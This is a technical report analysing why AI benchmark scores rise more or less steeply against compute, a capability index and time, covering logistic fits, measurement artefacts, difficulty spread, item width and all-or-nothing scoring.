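MATH Level 5 has no figure for Qwen1.5 because the 32-billion-parameter model scores 7% and the 110-billion-parameter model 0%, which makes no sense as a measure of ability. The leaderboard's other two benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, are left out because their scores barely rise above guessing. Correcting for guessing makes a large difference when scores are this low. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Llama 3.1 8B scores 27% and the 70B version 36%. The raw scores imply that the rise from low to high scores spans almost ten orders of magnitude, but correcting for the 25% expected from guessing reduces this to a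 little over two.

The rise in scores spans close to four orders of magnitude of compute on BIG-Bench Hard in all three families, and between about four and a half and six on MMLU-Pro. On IFEval and MATH Level 5, steepness against compute depends strongly on the training recipe. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same sizes and the same number of training tokens, but the rise is 2.7 times as long in Llama 3.1 on IFEval and almost twice as long on MATH Level 5. On IFEval, the 8B model improved from 48% to 79% between the two versions, while the 70B model improved only from 81% to 87%. This narrowed the gap between the small and large models, so the curve became shallower even though both models had improved.

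A much larger dataset shows the same division. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used scores from thousands of open models on the same six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, which approximates the best result a developer can reliably expect. They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period still held in the next. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many new models scored above the old curve.

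The reason seems to be the training that follows the initial pass over large amounts of text. Zhang and colleagues find that this later training raises scores most on IFEval and MATH Level 5, and much less on the other four benchmarks. They plot scores against the compute used in initial training only, so gains from the later training shift the curve upward.

Zhang and colleagues also modelled how scores on two of the benchmarks depend on model size and release date. In the latest data, a given proportional increase in size adds 1.6 times as much to the log-odds on MATH Level 5 as on MMLU-Pro. In earlier data, size made little difference on either benchmark. Release date has a larger effect. Over the period the dataset covers, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rises from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The log-odds rise by 6.2 on MATH Level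 5 and by 2.7 on MMLU-Pro, after correcting MMLU-Pro for guessing.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) had already fitted S-curves against compute for BIG-Bench Hard and for MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. It used 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and overall scores on both benchmarks rose fairly smoothly. When the researchers hid the larger models and predicted their scores one order of magnitude of compute ahead, the average error was 6 percentage points, though single tasks were harder to predict than whole benchmarks. The predictions needed scores that had already started to rise, because scores near the bottom of the curve give little information about how steep the climb will be. Estimates for any benchmark on which every model still does badly have the same problem.

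### Whether the order holds across the axes

Few benchmarks have usable measurements on more than one axis, so a full ranking isn't possible. Scores rise faster on OTIS Mock AIME than on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 when measured against either calendar time or capability, but that agreement is weak evidence because both comparisons use many of the same models.

The order of benchmarks by steepness can change when scores are plotted against training compute instead of ECI. OTIS Mock AIME has the shortest rise of the benchmarks fitted against ECI. Yet when Zhang and colleagues plotted the scores of leading models against training compute, they found no sign that more compute improved results on it or on MATH Level 5. They did find a clear improvement on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's questions. GSM8K is less steep than OTIS Mock AIME against ECI, but its scores climbed steeply with compute among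 the Llama 2 models. MATH Level 5 has a shorter rise than MMLU-Pro in the Llama 3 family but a longer one in Llama 3.1.

Capability is the most reliable of the three axes for comparing benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues tested how well an S-curve predicted later models' scores on the six leaderboard benchmarks. The typical error was about 7 percentage points when they used a general capability score derived from other benchmarks, 8 with Elo ratings, 10 with training compute and 15 with release dates.

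Several of the measurements seem to fit the idea that scores rise quickly on narrow benchmarks and slowly on broad ones. ARC-AGI-2 uses a single kind of puzzle and OTIS Mock AIME a single style of mathematics contest, and scores on both climbed within about a year. Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects, and its scores are on course to take about three years to climb. MMLU-Pro is also broad, and in all three model families its scores rise over a wider range of compute than those on BIG-Bench Hard.

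But BIG-Bench Hard is a mixture of different tasks, and WeirdML, which covers only machine learning, has the longest rise of any benchmark measured here against ECI. GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME are the hardest pair to square with the idea that more uniform benchmarks rise faster. Both consist entirely of school mathematics problems. GSM8K's problems are simpler and more uniform, yet going from low to high scores on it takes nearly twice as large a gain in capability as on OTIS Mock AIME.

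## The view that the differences are partly artefacts of measurement

In ECI points, the 10–90 rise is nearly twice as long on GSM8K (from about 90 to 125) as on OTIS Mock AIME (from about 129 to 147). Because these ranges don't overlap, comparing their lengths only makes sense if a point near 100 represents as much capability as a point near 140. In *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that nobody knows whether it does. He considers benchmark scores decent evidence that one model is better than another, but very poor evidence of how much better.

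### The shared-shape assumption

The logistic formula converts scores into distances. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% takes one unit of capability, going from 73% to 88% takes another, and going from 88% to 95% takes roughly one more. The formula assumes that these steps are equally large, which can't be inferred from the scores. It also assumes that the curves for all benchmarks, whether they test coding or science, have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Lewis finds this implausible in principle, and adds that real benchmark curves are S-shaped only to varying degrees.

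Without the assumption, the distances are no longer determined. Let f be any strictly increasing function, and define a new capability scale C′ = f(C). A benchmark whose score was σ(α(C − D)) now has the score σ(α(f⁻¹(C′) − D)). The new curve has a different shape but fits the data equally well. If each benchmark may have its own shape, no set of scores can show that C is a better scale than C′. Capability is then known only "up to a monotonic transformation", which means that the scores determine only the order of the models.

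If, for example, each ECI point above 127 stood for twice as much capability as a point below it, the rise on OTIS Mock AIME would take 34–38 points instead of 17–19. The rise on GSM8K would stay at 29–36, so the difference in steepness would disappear. Both curves would still look almost perfectly logistic, because nearly all of each climb lies on one side of the break. The break would be detectable only on benchmarks whose scores climb across it.

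Lewis reports that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, which gives some reason to suspect a distortion of about this size. Newer benchmarks may really cover a narrower range of capability, or the scale may be compressed at the top. GSM8K dates from 2021 and OTIS Mock AIME from 2024, so the difference between their slopes could be an instance of this general pattern and have little to do with either benchmark.

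The choice of items also affects the shape of a benchmark's score curve. On the original main set of FrontierMath, a model that solves 60 more problems than its predecessor gains 20 percentage points, whether it is much better at mathematics in general or has only gained one skill that all 60 problems require. It can even be unclear which of two models is better, as when one solves 40% of the main set and 20% of Tier 4 and the other solves 60% and 5%.

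### A straight line fits as well

Ho and colleagues tried a clipped straight line in place of the logistic curve. With the same number of parameters (253), it fits marginally better by R² (the share of variation explained), at 0.868 against 0.864, but slightly worse by a second criterion, the AIC. The data don't clearly show which fits better.

A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, where the score rises by α/4 per unit of capability. A straight line with that gradient rises from 10% to 90% over 0.8/(α/4) = 3.2/α units of capability, compared with 4.39/α for the logistic curve. If every benchmark follows a straight line, these ranges all shrink by the same proportion and comparisons between benchmarks still hold. If one benchmark is straight and another logistic, treating them alike could misstate the ratio of their ranges by a factor of 4.39/3.2, or about 1.4. Between 20% and 80%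 the factor is only about 1.2, so comparisons are safer in the middle of the curve.

### Slopes from few scores

Even if the logistic shape is right, the slopes are estimates from little data, with only about five scores for each of the 253 parameters.

Measurement artefacts are worst for new benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them. Ho and colleagues warn that such scores lie on the flat part of the curve and make a benchmark look harder than it is. They also make the estimated slope unreliable. Suppose a model with an ECI of 130 scores 2% on a 100-item test and a model at 140 scores 5%. The log-odds rise by 0.95 over those ten points, which implies that scores rise from 10% to 90% over 46 ECI points, with a midpoint at 171. If the weaker model had answered one fewer item correctly, the estimated rise would take 27 points and the midpoint would be 158.

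FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 has a milder form of this problem. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 nano (high reasoning) has an ECI of 138.8 and scores 8%, while GPT-5 mini (medium reasoning) has an ECI of 142.0 and scores 19%. After the ceiling correction, this pair implies a rise of about 12 points, half the 22–25 implied by other pairs. The two models' ECIs differ by only about three points, and the 90% interval for a single model can be twice that wide.

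The fitting procedure can hide differences in steepness as well as create them. Ho and colleagues regularise their fit, which means that they add a penalty for large parameter values. This prevents extreme estimates where scores are scarce, but it also pulls slopes towards zero, most strongly for the benchmarks with the least data. According to Lewis, removing the penalty widens the gap between newer and older benchmarks from a factor of about 1.5 to about 2.

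### The circularity of index-based slopes

A benchmark's slope on the ECI describes how its scores change with the index, but Epoch AI computes the index partly from those same scores. The original dataset has an average of about seven scores per model, so a typical benchmark supplies about a seventh of the evidence of a model's capability.

Steep benchmarks have more influence on the capability estimate. In a least-squares fit, a score's weight in the estimate grows with the square of the curve's gradient at that point. At the midpoint, a benchmark with a slope of 4 has a gradient of 1, and a benchmark with a slope of 1 has a gradient of 0.25, so the steep one counts sixteen times as much for a model near both midpoints. Several steep benchmarks that test similar skills could make the index mainly reflect those skills, and their scores would then follow the index closely because they had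 largely defined it. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight.

Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared just as reasoning models did. This could have skewed the index towards what the new models do best, making their gains look larger and the new benchmarks look steeper. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, but WeirdML, a benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration in 2024 when plotted alone, which is consistent with his suspicion.

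The remedy is to leave a benchmark out of the index used to explain its scores. Pimpale and colleagues did this and their forecasts were still fairly accurate, so general capability is more than a restatement of the scores. But the ECI slopes for GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME come from the full index, which includes both benchmarks.

### How reliable the estimated slopes are

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied the stability of slopes in more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their slope is not the α of an S-curve. It is the number of percentage points by which a raw score rises when a model has ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. They compute its reliability as

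reliability = β² / (β² + V)

where β is the average slope and V is the variance of the slope across benchmarks, model architectures, contributors (the accounts that submitted the models) and types of deployment, such as chat versions. A value near 1 means that the slope is much the same everywhere. The result is 0.53. Put another way, the standard deviation of the slope is 94% of its average.

Because V includes the differences between benchmarks, reliability will be low even with perfect measurement if some benchmarks really are steeper than others. The breakdown of V is therefore more useful here. The shares that Hardy and colleagues report add up to 30% of the variance for consistent differences between benchmarks, and 23% for differences that appear only with particular architectures, contributors or deployments. The remaining 47% raises or lowers the slope on all six benchmarks together,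 so it doesn't affect their order.

A little over half of the variation that matters for comparing benchmarks is therefore consistent, and the rest depends on whose models are tested. That agrees with the Llama results, in which MATH Level 5 was steeper than MMLU-Pro in one family and shallower in the next. The split is only approximate because there are just six benchmarks and many combinations of architecture and contributor are rare. Raw slopes also depend on where the models fall on the curve, as well as on how steep the curve is. If most models are still guessing on a benchmark, its slope will be low even if its curve is steep further up.

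Hardy and colleagues report a second coefficient, 0.97, for a different slope. They fitted a statistical model to answers on individual items, giving each AI model one general ability that helps on every item and a specific ability for each benchmark. The slope measures how general ability grows with the number of parameters. The formula is the same, but V now describes how much this slope varies between random samples of items and between contributors. The slope's standard deviation is only about 18% of its average.

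The authors caution that the two coefficients are not directly interchangeable. The high one supports using a common capability axis, because larger models come out as more capable almost regardless of which items are in the sample, but it does not support the slope of any particular benchmark. For the specific abilities, the coefficient ranges from 0.05 on BIG-Bench Hard to 0.57 on MMLU-Pro. These low values are due partly to the formula rather than noise, because it gives a number near zero whenever the slope is near zero, as it is for BIG-Bench Hard.

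### Replies on behalf of the index

When Ho and colleagues replaced WinoGrande with other anchor benchmarks, the estimated capabilities and difficulties hardly changed. This result was almost guaranteed, because the anchor only sets the units. Without the regularisation penalty, a new anchor would multiply every slope by the same factor and leave the ratios between benchmarks unchanged, whether or not those ratios were correct.

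Dropping benchmarks at random is a tougher test. Across 100 random selections, the median pace of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This supports the overall trend in capability. But all the refits use the same curve shape, and individual slopes could have large errors even if the average pace is stable.

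Lewis himself also notes, in the index's favour, that the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so a chart of progress looks much the same if equal steps replace the estimated distances between them. He takes this to mean that the exact choice of curve matters little for the broad picture.

A correlation of 0.97 between two scales does not ensure that benchmarks have similar slopes on both. If models are spread evenly along a scale and its upper half is stretched threefold, the new scale still correlates at 0.97 with the original, but every benchmark that climbs in the upper half now rises over three times the distance.

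Evidence from outside the index would be stronger. Ho and colleagues find that their capability estimates predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. However, METR's method also uses a logistic formula, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of task length. Its tasks also come from several sets, and Lewis argues that success changes more sharply with capability on the longer tasks than on the very short ones. If so, both measures could share a distortion that places the break around 2024 in each.

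### Which differences are too large to be artefacts

Some comparisons don't depend on distances on the scale. If one benchmark's climb from low to high scores falls entirely within another's, stretching the scale can't make the inner climb longer than the outer one.

ARC-AGI and WeirdML pass this test. Their fitted curves have the same midpoint, but the score rises from 20% to 80% between about 139 and 152 on ARC-AGI and between about 128 and 163 on WeirdML. The slopes differ by a factor of 2.6, well above the 1.4 that a difference between straight and logistic curves could produce. Circularity and sparse data could still change the exact ratio, but they seem unlikely to reverse the order.

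The gap in speed between FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam is also real, and can be shown without an index or an S-curve. Within the same period, scores on Tier 4 started lower, ended higher and rose in less time. This would still be true if the highest achievable score on Humanity's Last Exam were 80%. The same comparison holds for ARC-AGI-2 if its provisional scores are confirmed. These results show that scores rose faster on Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2, though perhaps because models improved unusually fast at the skills those benchmarks test.

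MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard are a borderline case. In all three model families, scores rise over a wider range of compute on MMLU-Pro than on BIG-Bench Hard. Each comparison uses the same models for both benchmarks, so the order is fairly credible. But the range is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as wide, and a difference in curve shape could largely explain that.

The gap between OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 could easily be an artefact. It is a few ECI points, and the FrontierMath figure depends on an estimated ceiling and on models that score below the midpoint.

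GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME also fail the test, because their scores rise over different parts of the scale. If the scale is compressed by a factor of 1.5 to 2 at the top, the two curves are equally steep. GSM8K may therefore not have the shallower curve, which weakens what looked like the best counterexample to the idea that more uniform benchmarks rise faster. WeirdML's long rise is a stronger objection to that idea.

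## The view that the spread of difficulty sets the steepness

WeirdML's curve is much shallower than ARC-AGI's, and the difference is probably not an artefact of measurement. One explanation is that WeirdML's items vary more in difficulty. Epoch AI describes the slope parameter as an indication of the range of difficulties among a benchmark's problems. It also notes that when the curve is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark will probably saturate quickly.

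In an idealised case, every item on a benchmark has a sharp capability threshold, so that models below it always fail and models above it always succeed. The score is the share of items whose thresholds lie below the model's capability. If all the thresholds lie between 138 and 142 on the ECI, the score goes from 0% to 100% as capability grows by four points. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 120 to 160, each point of capability adds 2.5 percentage points to the score, so the same rise takes 40 points.

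Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the same process item by item. In their model, an item separates the leading AI models best when its difficulty is close to their capability. Easy items stop being informative first, and the remaining differences between models come from the hardest ones. They also argue that difficulties have a long tail on the hard side, so models solve most items early and leave a few unsolved for a long time. The score curve for such a benchmark would be lopsided, slowing near the top. However, they base the shape of the tail largely on research into human tests, and that shape may differ for AI models.

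Ho and colleagues assumed that the slope parameter reflects the spread of difficulty, but they did not test this assumption. They used average scores for whole benchmarks because many benchmarks have no available results for individual items. A model that averages 50% might always solve the easier half of the items, or it might solve every item half the time.

### From item difficulties to a 10–90 rise

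Models slightly below a real item's difficulty sometimes solve it, and models slightly above it sometimes fail. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore describes an item by the position and width of the boundary between failure and success. These two quantities are enough to derive the steepness of a whole benchmark.

Let d be an item's difficulty, and suppose that a model with capability C solves the item with probability

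P(solved) = Φ((C − d) / w)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve very similar to the logistic one. The item width, w, is a standard deviation here. A model whose capability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. The success rate rises to 84% when capability is one w above the difficulty and 98% when it is two w above.

Next, suppose that the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean D and standard deviation s, which is the difficulty spread. The benchmark score is the average of the formula above over all the items. To find it, imagine that each attempt adds a random disturbance e to the item's difficulty, with mean 0 and standard deviation w, and that the model succeeds when C is greater than d + e. This gives the same probability of success as before. The score is then the probability that d + e is below C for an item picked at random. Since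 d and e are independent and normal, their sum is normal too, and their variances add:

score = Φ((C − D) / √(s² + w²))

The benchmark's curve has the same shape as an item's curve but a larger width, √(s² + w²). A normal curve reaches 10% at 1.28 standard deviations below its midpoint and 90% at 1.28 above, so

10–90 rise = 2.56 √(s² + w²)

On a logistic curve the rise is 4.39/α. Setting the two equal gives α ≈ 1.71 / √(s² + w²). The slope parameter therefore reflects both the difficulty spread, as Epoch AI describes, and item width.

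The table uses an illustrative value of w = 5 ECI points. The last column assumes the frontier gains 14 to 15 ECI points a year, roughly its recent pace.

| Difficulty spread s | Total width | 10–90 rise, ECI points | Years at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 13 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 15 | 1.0–1.1 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 18 | 1.2–1.3 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 33 | 2.2–2.4 |
| 20 | 20.6 | 53 | 3.5–3.8 |

Because the two widths combine as squares, the larger one mostly determines the length of the rise. Narrowing the spread from 12 points to 3 shortens the rise by 18 points, but narrowing it from 3 to 0 shortens it by only 2 more. Once s is well below w, making the items more alike has almost no effect on steepness, so two very uniform benchmarks should have nearly the same rise even if one is much more uniform than the other.

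It also follows that no benchmark with w = 5 can have a rise shorter than 13 ECI points. OTIS Mock AIME is consistent with this limit, but the rough conversions from calendar time gave rises of only 5 to 11 points for ARC-AGI-3, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4. A small difficulty spread alone cannot explain rises that short. Either w is below 5 on these benchmarks, or models improved faster at them than the index suggests.

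A measured rise determines only the sum s² + w². ARC-AGI's 21 points correspond to a total width of about 8, and WeirdML's 55 points to about 21. If w is 5 on both, the spreads are about 6.5 for ARC-AGI and 21 for WeirdML. If w is 8 on both, they are about 2 and 20. WeirdML has the larger spread in both cases, but only because w is assumed to be the same for both benchmarks. WeirdML could instead have unusually wide items, which is plausible because its scores are average accuracies.

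The formula still works fairly well when its assumptions don't hold exactly. If items differ in width, the average of their squared widths replaces w². If the difficulties don't follow a normal distribution, the variances still add, but the factor of 2.56 changes and the curve may have a different shape. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of 125 and the other half 155, with w = 5. The formula gives a rise of 40 points, and the true figure is 38. But the curve is almost flat in the middle. As capability grows from 133 to 147, about a year of progress, the score rises only from 47% to 53%.

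### The designer's trade-off

Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, compare a benchmark to a measuring instrument that is sensitive over a limited range. A designer with 1,000 questions can give them all roughly the same difficulty, which produces a steep curve. The test is then very good at separating models near that level but nearly useless for any others. Varying the difficulty widely lets the test cover a longer range, but only a few questions are informative about any particular model, so the results are noisier.

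The uncertainty in a model's estimated capability is the random error in its score divided by the gradient of the curve at that point. The table gives this uncertainty for two 100-item tests, again with w = 5, assuming that results on different items are independent and that the item difficulties are known.

| Model's distance from the midpoint | Error with s = 0 | Error with s = 12 |
|---|---|---|
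| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 21 | 1.7 |

*Standard error of the estimated capability. All figures are in ECI points.*

The uniform test is more precise within about 8 points of its midpoint, a range that the frontier crosses in a little over a year. Outside that range, the varied test is better. At 20 points from the midpoint, the uniform test is no longer useful because nearly every model scores 0% or 100%. Four times as many questions would halve all the errors, but with a fixed number, the designer has to choose between ranking today's models precisely and having a test that still works in two or three years.

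A benchmark of mostly easy questions can also make two models look nearly tied when one is much better on hard questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes two checks on a benchmark's mix of difficulties. One is the Wasserstein distance between the benchmark's difficulties and those the designer wants to cover. This is roughly how far the items would have to move along the difficulty scale, on average, for the two to match. The other is the largest gap between neighbouring difficulties. In the example with items at 125 and 155, that gap is 30 points, and the flat stretch of the curve lies inside it.

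### Breadth of subject is something else

The formula doesn't include the number of subjects a benchmark covers, so a test on a single subject can have a very long rise if its questions run from trivial to research level.

In mathematics, for example, GSM8K has its midpoint at an ECI of about 107.5, OTIS Mock AIME at about 138, and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 at about 150. If the three were combined into one equally weighted benchmark, their estimated rises imply that the combined score would reach 10% at an ECI of about 101, where models solve some 30% of the GSM8K items and almost nothing else. It would reach 90% at about 155, where nearly all the remaining failures are on FrontierMath. The rise would be about 54 points, three times as long as on OTIS Mock AIME alone, although every item is still a mathematics problem. Stretching the capability scale could not make the combined benchmark's rise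 the shorter of the two, because it covers the whole range of the OTIS Mock AIME rise.

A test can cover many subjects and still be uniformly hard. Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects, and its sample questions include one on the tail muscles of hummingbirds and another on closed syllables in a Hebrew psalm. If these two questions are equally difficult for models, including both adds nothing to the spread of difficulty.

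Breadth does affect the spread indirectly when some subjects are harder than others, because the total variance is the variance within subjects plus the variance between their averages. Suppose a benchmark covers ten subjects, each with a spread of 5 points, and w = 5. If the subjects all have the same average difficulty, the rise spans 18 ECI points. It spans 22 if the averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, and 36 if they have a standard deviation of 12. Broad benchmarks could therefore rise more slowly on average even if breadth itself had no effect. A test of the effect of breadth would have to compare benchmarks with the same difficulty spread.

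Questions written from one template can still vary a lot in difficulty. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) used a regression to study whether benchmarks had saturated, and found that age and test set size had the most consistent effects, while templated wording had no strong effect. This is consistent with difficulty mattering and surface similarity not mattering, but the evidence is indirect, because an easy benchmark with a shallow curve can saturate just by being around long enough.

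### How designers narrow the spread

Some benchmarks, such as MATH Level 5 and FrontierMath Tier 4, narrow the spread by using only one level of an existing scale. This works to the extent that human judgements of difficulty match what models find hard.

A more direct method is to discard the items that current models already solve. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used this method. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. Before submission, several leading models tried to answer each question. It went on to human reviewers only if the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer options.

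The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions were too hard for the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the writers improve these questions, and a second round of review selected the final set. The public version has 2,500 questions.

Phan and colleagues say that this design partly caused the low initial scores. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. The scores were above zero because a model that failed a question during the screening may answer it correctly the next time. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into small gains near the bottom of the scale.

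Suppose the candidate questions have a spread of 20 ECI points, and such a filter removes every question that is easier than the average. The remaining questions have a spread of about 12 points. With w = 5, the curve's rise shortens from 53 points to about 33, and its midpoint moves up by about 14 points, or roughly a year of progress. Screening against models leaves the spread a little wider than this, because some easy questions get through when the models happen to fail them.

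The filter removes only the easiest questions. The remaining questions are most common just above the cut-off and become rarer as they get harder. In the example, raising the score from 10% to 50% therefore takes a gain of 13 ECI points, and raising it from 50% to 90% takes another 20. Scores on filtered benchmarks should rise quickly soon after release and more slowly later.

Cost may limit how hard the questions get, though nothing in the procedure does. Esposito and Zhang assume that each further step in difficulty costs more than the last, because fewer experts can write and check harder questions. If so, most contributors will stop once a question is just hard enough to defeat the current models, which narrows the spread of difficulty from above as well. A test made this way could saturate within a year or so, even if it covers a hundred subjects.

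Humanity's Last Exam shows that putting every question through the same filter does not guarantee a steep curve. With w = 5, its provisional rise of about three years, or roughly 43 ECI points, requires a difficulty spread of 16 points among its questions. Such a spread is possible, since the questions range from historical details and local customs to mathematics at the highest level. Some may have been only slightly too hard for the models of early 2025, while others were far beyond them. But faulty questions or slow progress in some subjects could produce the same long rise, and the overall score is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

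### What would count against the account

A benchmark's score is by definition the average of its item scores, so its curve is the average of the item curves, and any variation in item difficulty must make that curve wider. The further claim that benchmarks differ in steepness mainly because their difficulty spreads differ needs evidence, because differences in the width of the item curves, or faster progress at some skills, could matter more.

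A plot of each benchmark's squared total width against its squared difficulty spread would test the formula. If w is about the same on every benchmark, the points should fall on a straight line with a gradient of 1 that meets the vertical axis at w². If they scatter widely around that line, the benchmarks must also differ in some other way. If a line fitted to the points is nearly flat, difficulty spread explains little of the variation in total width.

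Researchers can also compare a benchmark with parts of itself, which keeps the scoring rule the same and the subject nearly the same. If they split a benchmark with s = 12 and w = 5 into an easier half and a harder half, each half should have a rise of about 22 ECI points, compared with 33 for the whole. Random halves should both stay at 33. If s is only 3, sorting by difficulty should make almost no difference, reducing the rise from 15 points to about 14. The difficulties and the scores have to come from different groups of models. Otherwise an item that a few models happened to solve would count as easy, and the halves would look steeper than they are.

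A third test is to compare which items different models solve when they score 50%. With s = 12 and w = 5, a model with that score has less than a 1% chance on an item 12 points harder than average and more than a 99% chance on one 12 points easier, so all such models should solve largely the same half of the items. With s = 3 and the same w, the chances on items 3 points harder or easier than average are 27% and 73%, so two models with the same score should often succeed on different items.

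The clearest counterexample would be a benchmark whose scores rise faster than its measured spread of difficulty allows. With a spread of 10 points, the rise would be about 26 points long even if every item had a perfectly sharp threshold. A much shorter rise would mean that capability on that benchmark had grown faster than the general index, which is a different explanation of steepness.

A narrow spread combined with a shallow curve would be consistent with the formula, but it would show that the shallowness came mostly from item width. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports something close to this for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and HellaSwag, in which models choose a sensible continuation of a text. The items in each are nearly equal in difficulty, yet the tests' precision is low and about the same at every level of ability, as it would be if w were much larger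 than s. Under the trade-off that Ihle and Bynke describe, such tests should be very precise at one level.

All of these tests also assume that difficulty is a stable property of an item. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* checks this by measuring how far an item's results depart from the rule that stronger models should do at least as well as weaker ones. If many items on a benchmark failed the check, they would have no definite place on the capability scale, and the benchmark's difficulty spread would mean very little.

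The main obstacle is a shortage of results for individual items. For Humanity's Last Exam, the Stanford AIMS Lab has published results for 19 models on 1,792 questions, but for only 39% of the model-question pairs. That leaves about seven right-or-wrong results per question, too few to measure each question's difficulty precisely. Errors in the estimated difficulties would also make the spread look wider than it is, unless the analysis corrects for them.

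## The view that the questions and the scoring rule set the steepness

The steepness of a benchmark's curve depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty and on item width, the range of ability over which models go from usually failing a question to usually passing it. Some researchers attribute steep curves to narrow items, and especially to scoring rules that give no credit for nearly correct answers.

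This view comes from a dispute about "emergent abilities". Wei, Tay and colleagues used the term in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict them. On a graph, the score stays near chance over several model sizes and then climbs abruptly.

### Exact match and partial credit

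Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abrupt jumps in scores often come from the scoring rule. They tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers. Under exact match, which gives a point only if every digit is right, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers stayed near zero for the smaller models and then jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, and found that performance improved gradually.

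They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if the model has a separate chance of getting each digit wrong.

The pattern was similar in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the cases that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced a jump on purpose. Small models that recognise handwritten characters improved steadily with size, but their scores rose abruptly when they had to get three characters in a row right to earn a point.

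Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all. An answer of 2724 is only one edit away from the correct sum of 9724, but it is wrong by 7,000. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) accepts the argument about scoring but points out that many real tasks require every step to be right. Similarly, an athlete's jump height may grow smoothly with training while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

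This debate is about whether curves look abrupt. A short calculation answers the separate question of how much an all-or-nothing rule shortens the 10–90 rise.

### How much all-or-nothing scoring can steepen a curve

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) models a multi-step task by raising an S-shaped benchmark score to the power of the number of steps. The 10–90 rises below are original calculations from that formula, not published results.

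Suppose that a model completes one step with probability p = σ(x), where x is capability measured from the step's midpoint and multiplied by the slope. If a task has n equally hard, independent steps and earns a point only when all succeed, then

score = pⁿ

To find where the score reaches some level q, solve for p and then for x:

p = q^(1/n), x = ln(p / (1 − p))

With n = 10 and q = 0.9, p must be 0.9895, so x = 4.55. With q = 0.1, p must be 0.794, so x = 1.35. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore requires x to rise by 3.20.

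| Steps n | x at 10% | x at 50% | x at 90% | 10–90 rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 2 | −0.77 | 0.88 | 2.92 | 3.69 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1.91 | 3.85 | 3.31 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 2.63 | 4.55 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 3.76 | 4.97 | 6.86 | 3.10 |

The rise has a lower limit. When n is large, p must be close to 1, and q^(1/n) is approximately 1 − (−ln q)/n. Then x is approximately ln n − ln(−ln q), and subtracting the 10% point from the 90% point removes ln n:

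10–90 rise → ln(−ln 0.1) − ln(−ln 0.9) = ln(2.303 / 0.105) = 3.08

Adding steps to a task keeps moving its curve to the right but can never narrow it by more than 30%. If a single step has a rise of 20 ECI points, a ten-step task has a rise of about 15. Its midpoint is 12 points higher, which is ten months of progress at the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year.

The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller still, because the squares of item width and difficulty spread add together. Long tasks would reduce an item width of 5 points to about 3.5. This would shorten the benchmark's rise from 18 points to 16 if the difficulty spread is 5 points, and from 33 to 32 if the spread is 12.

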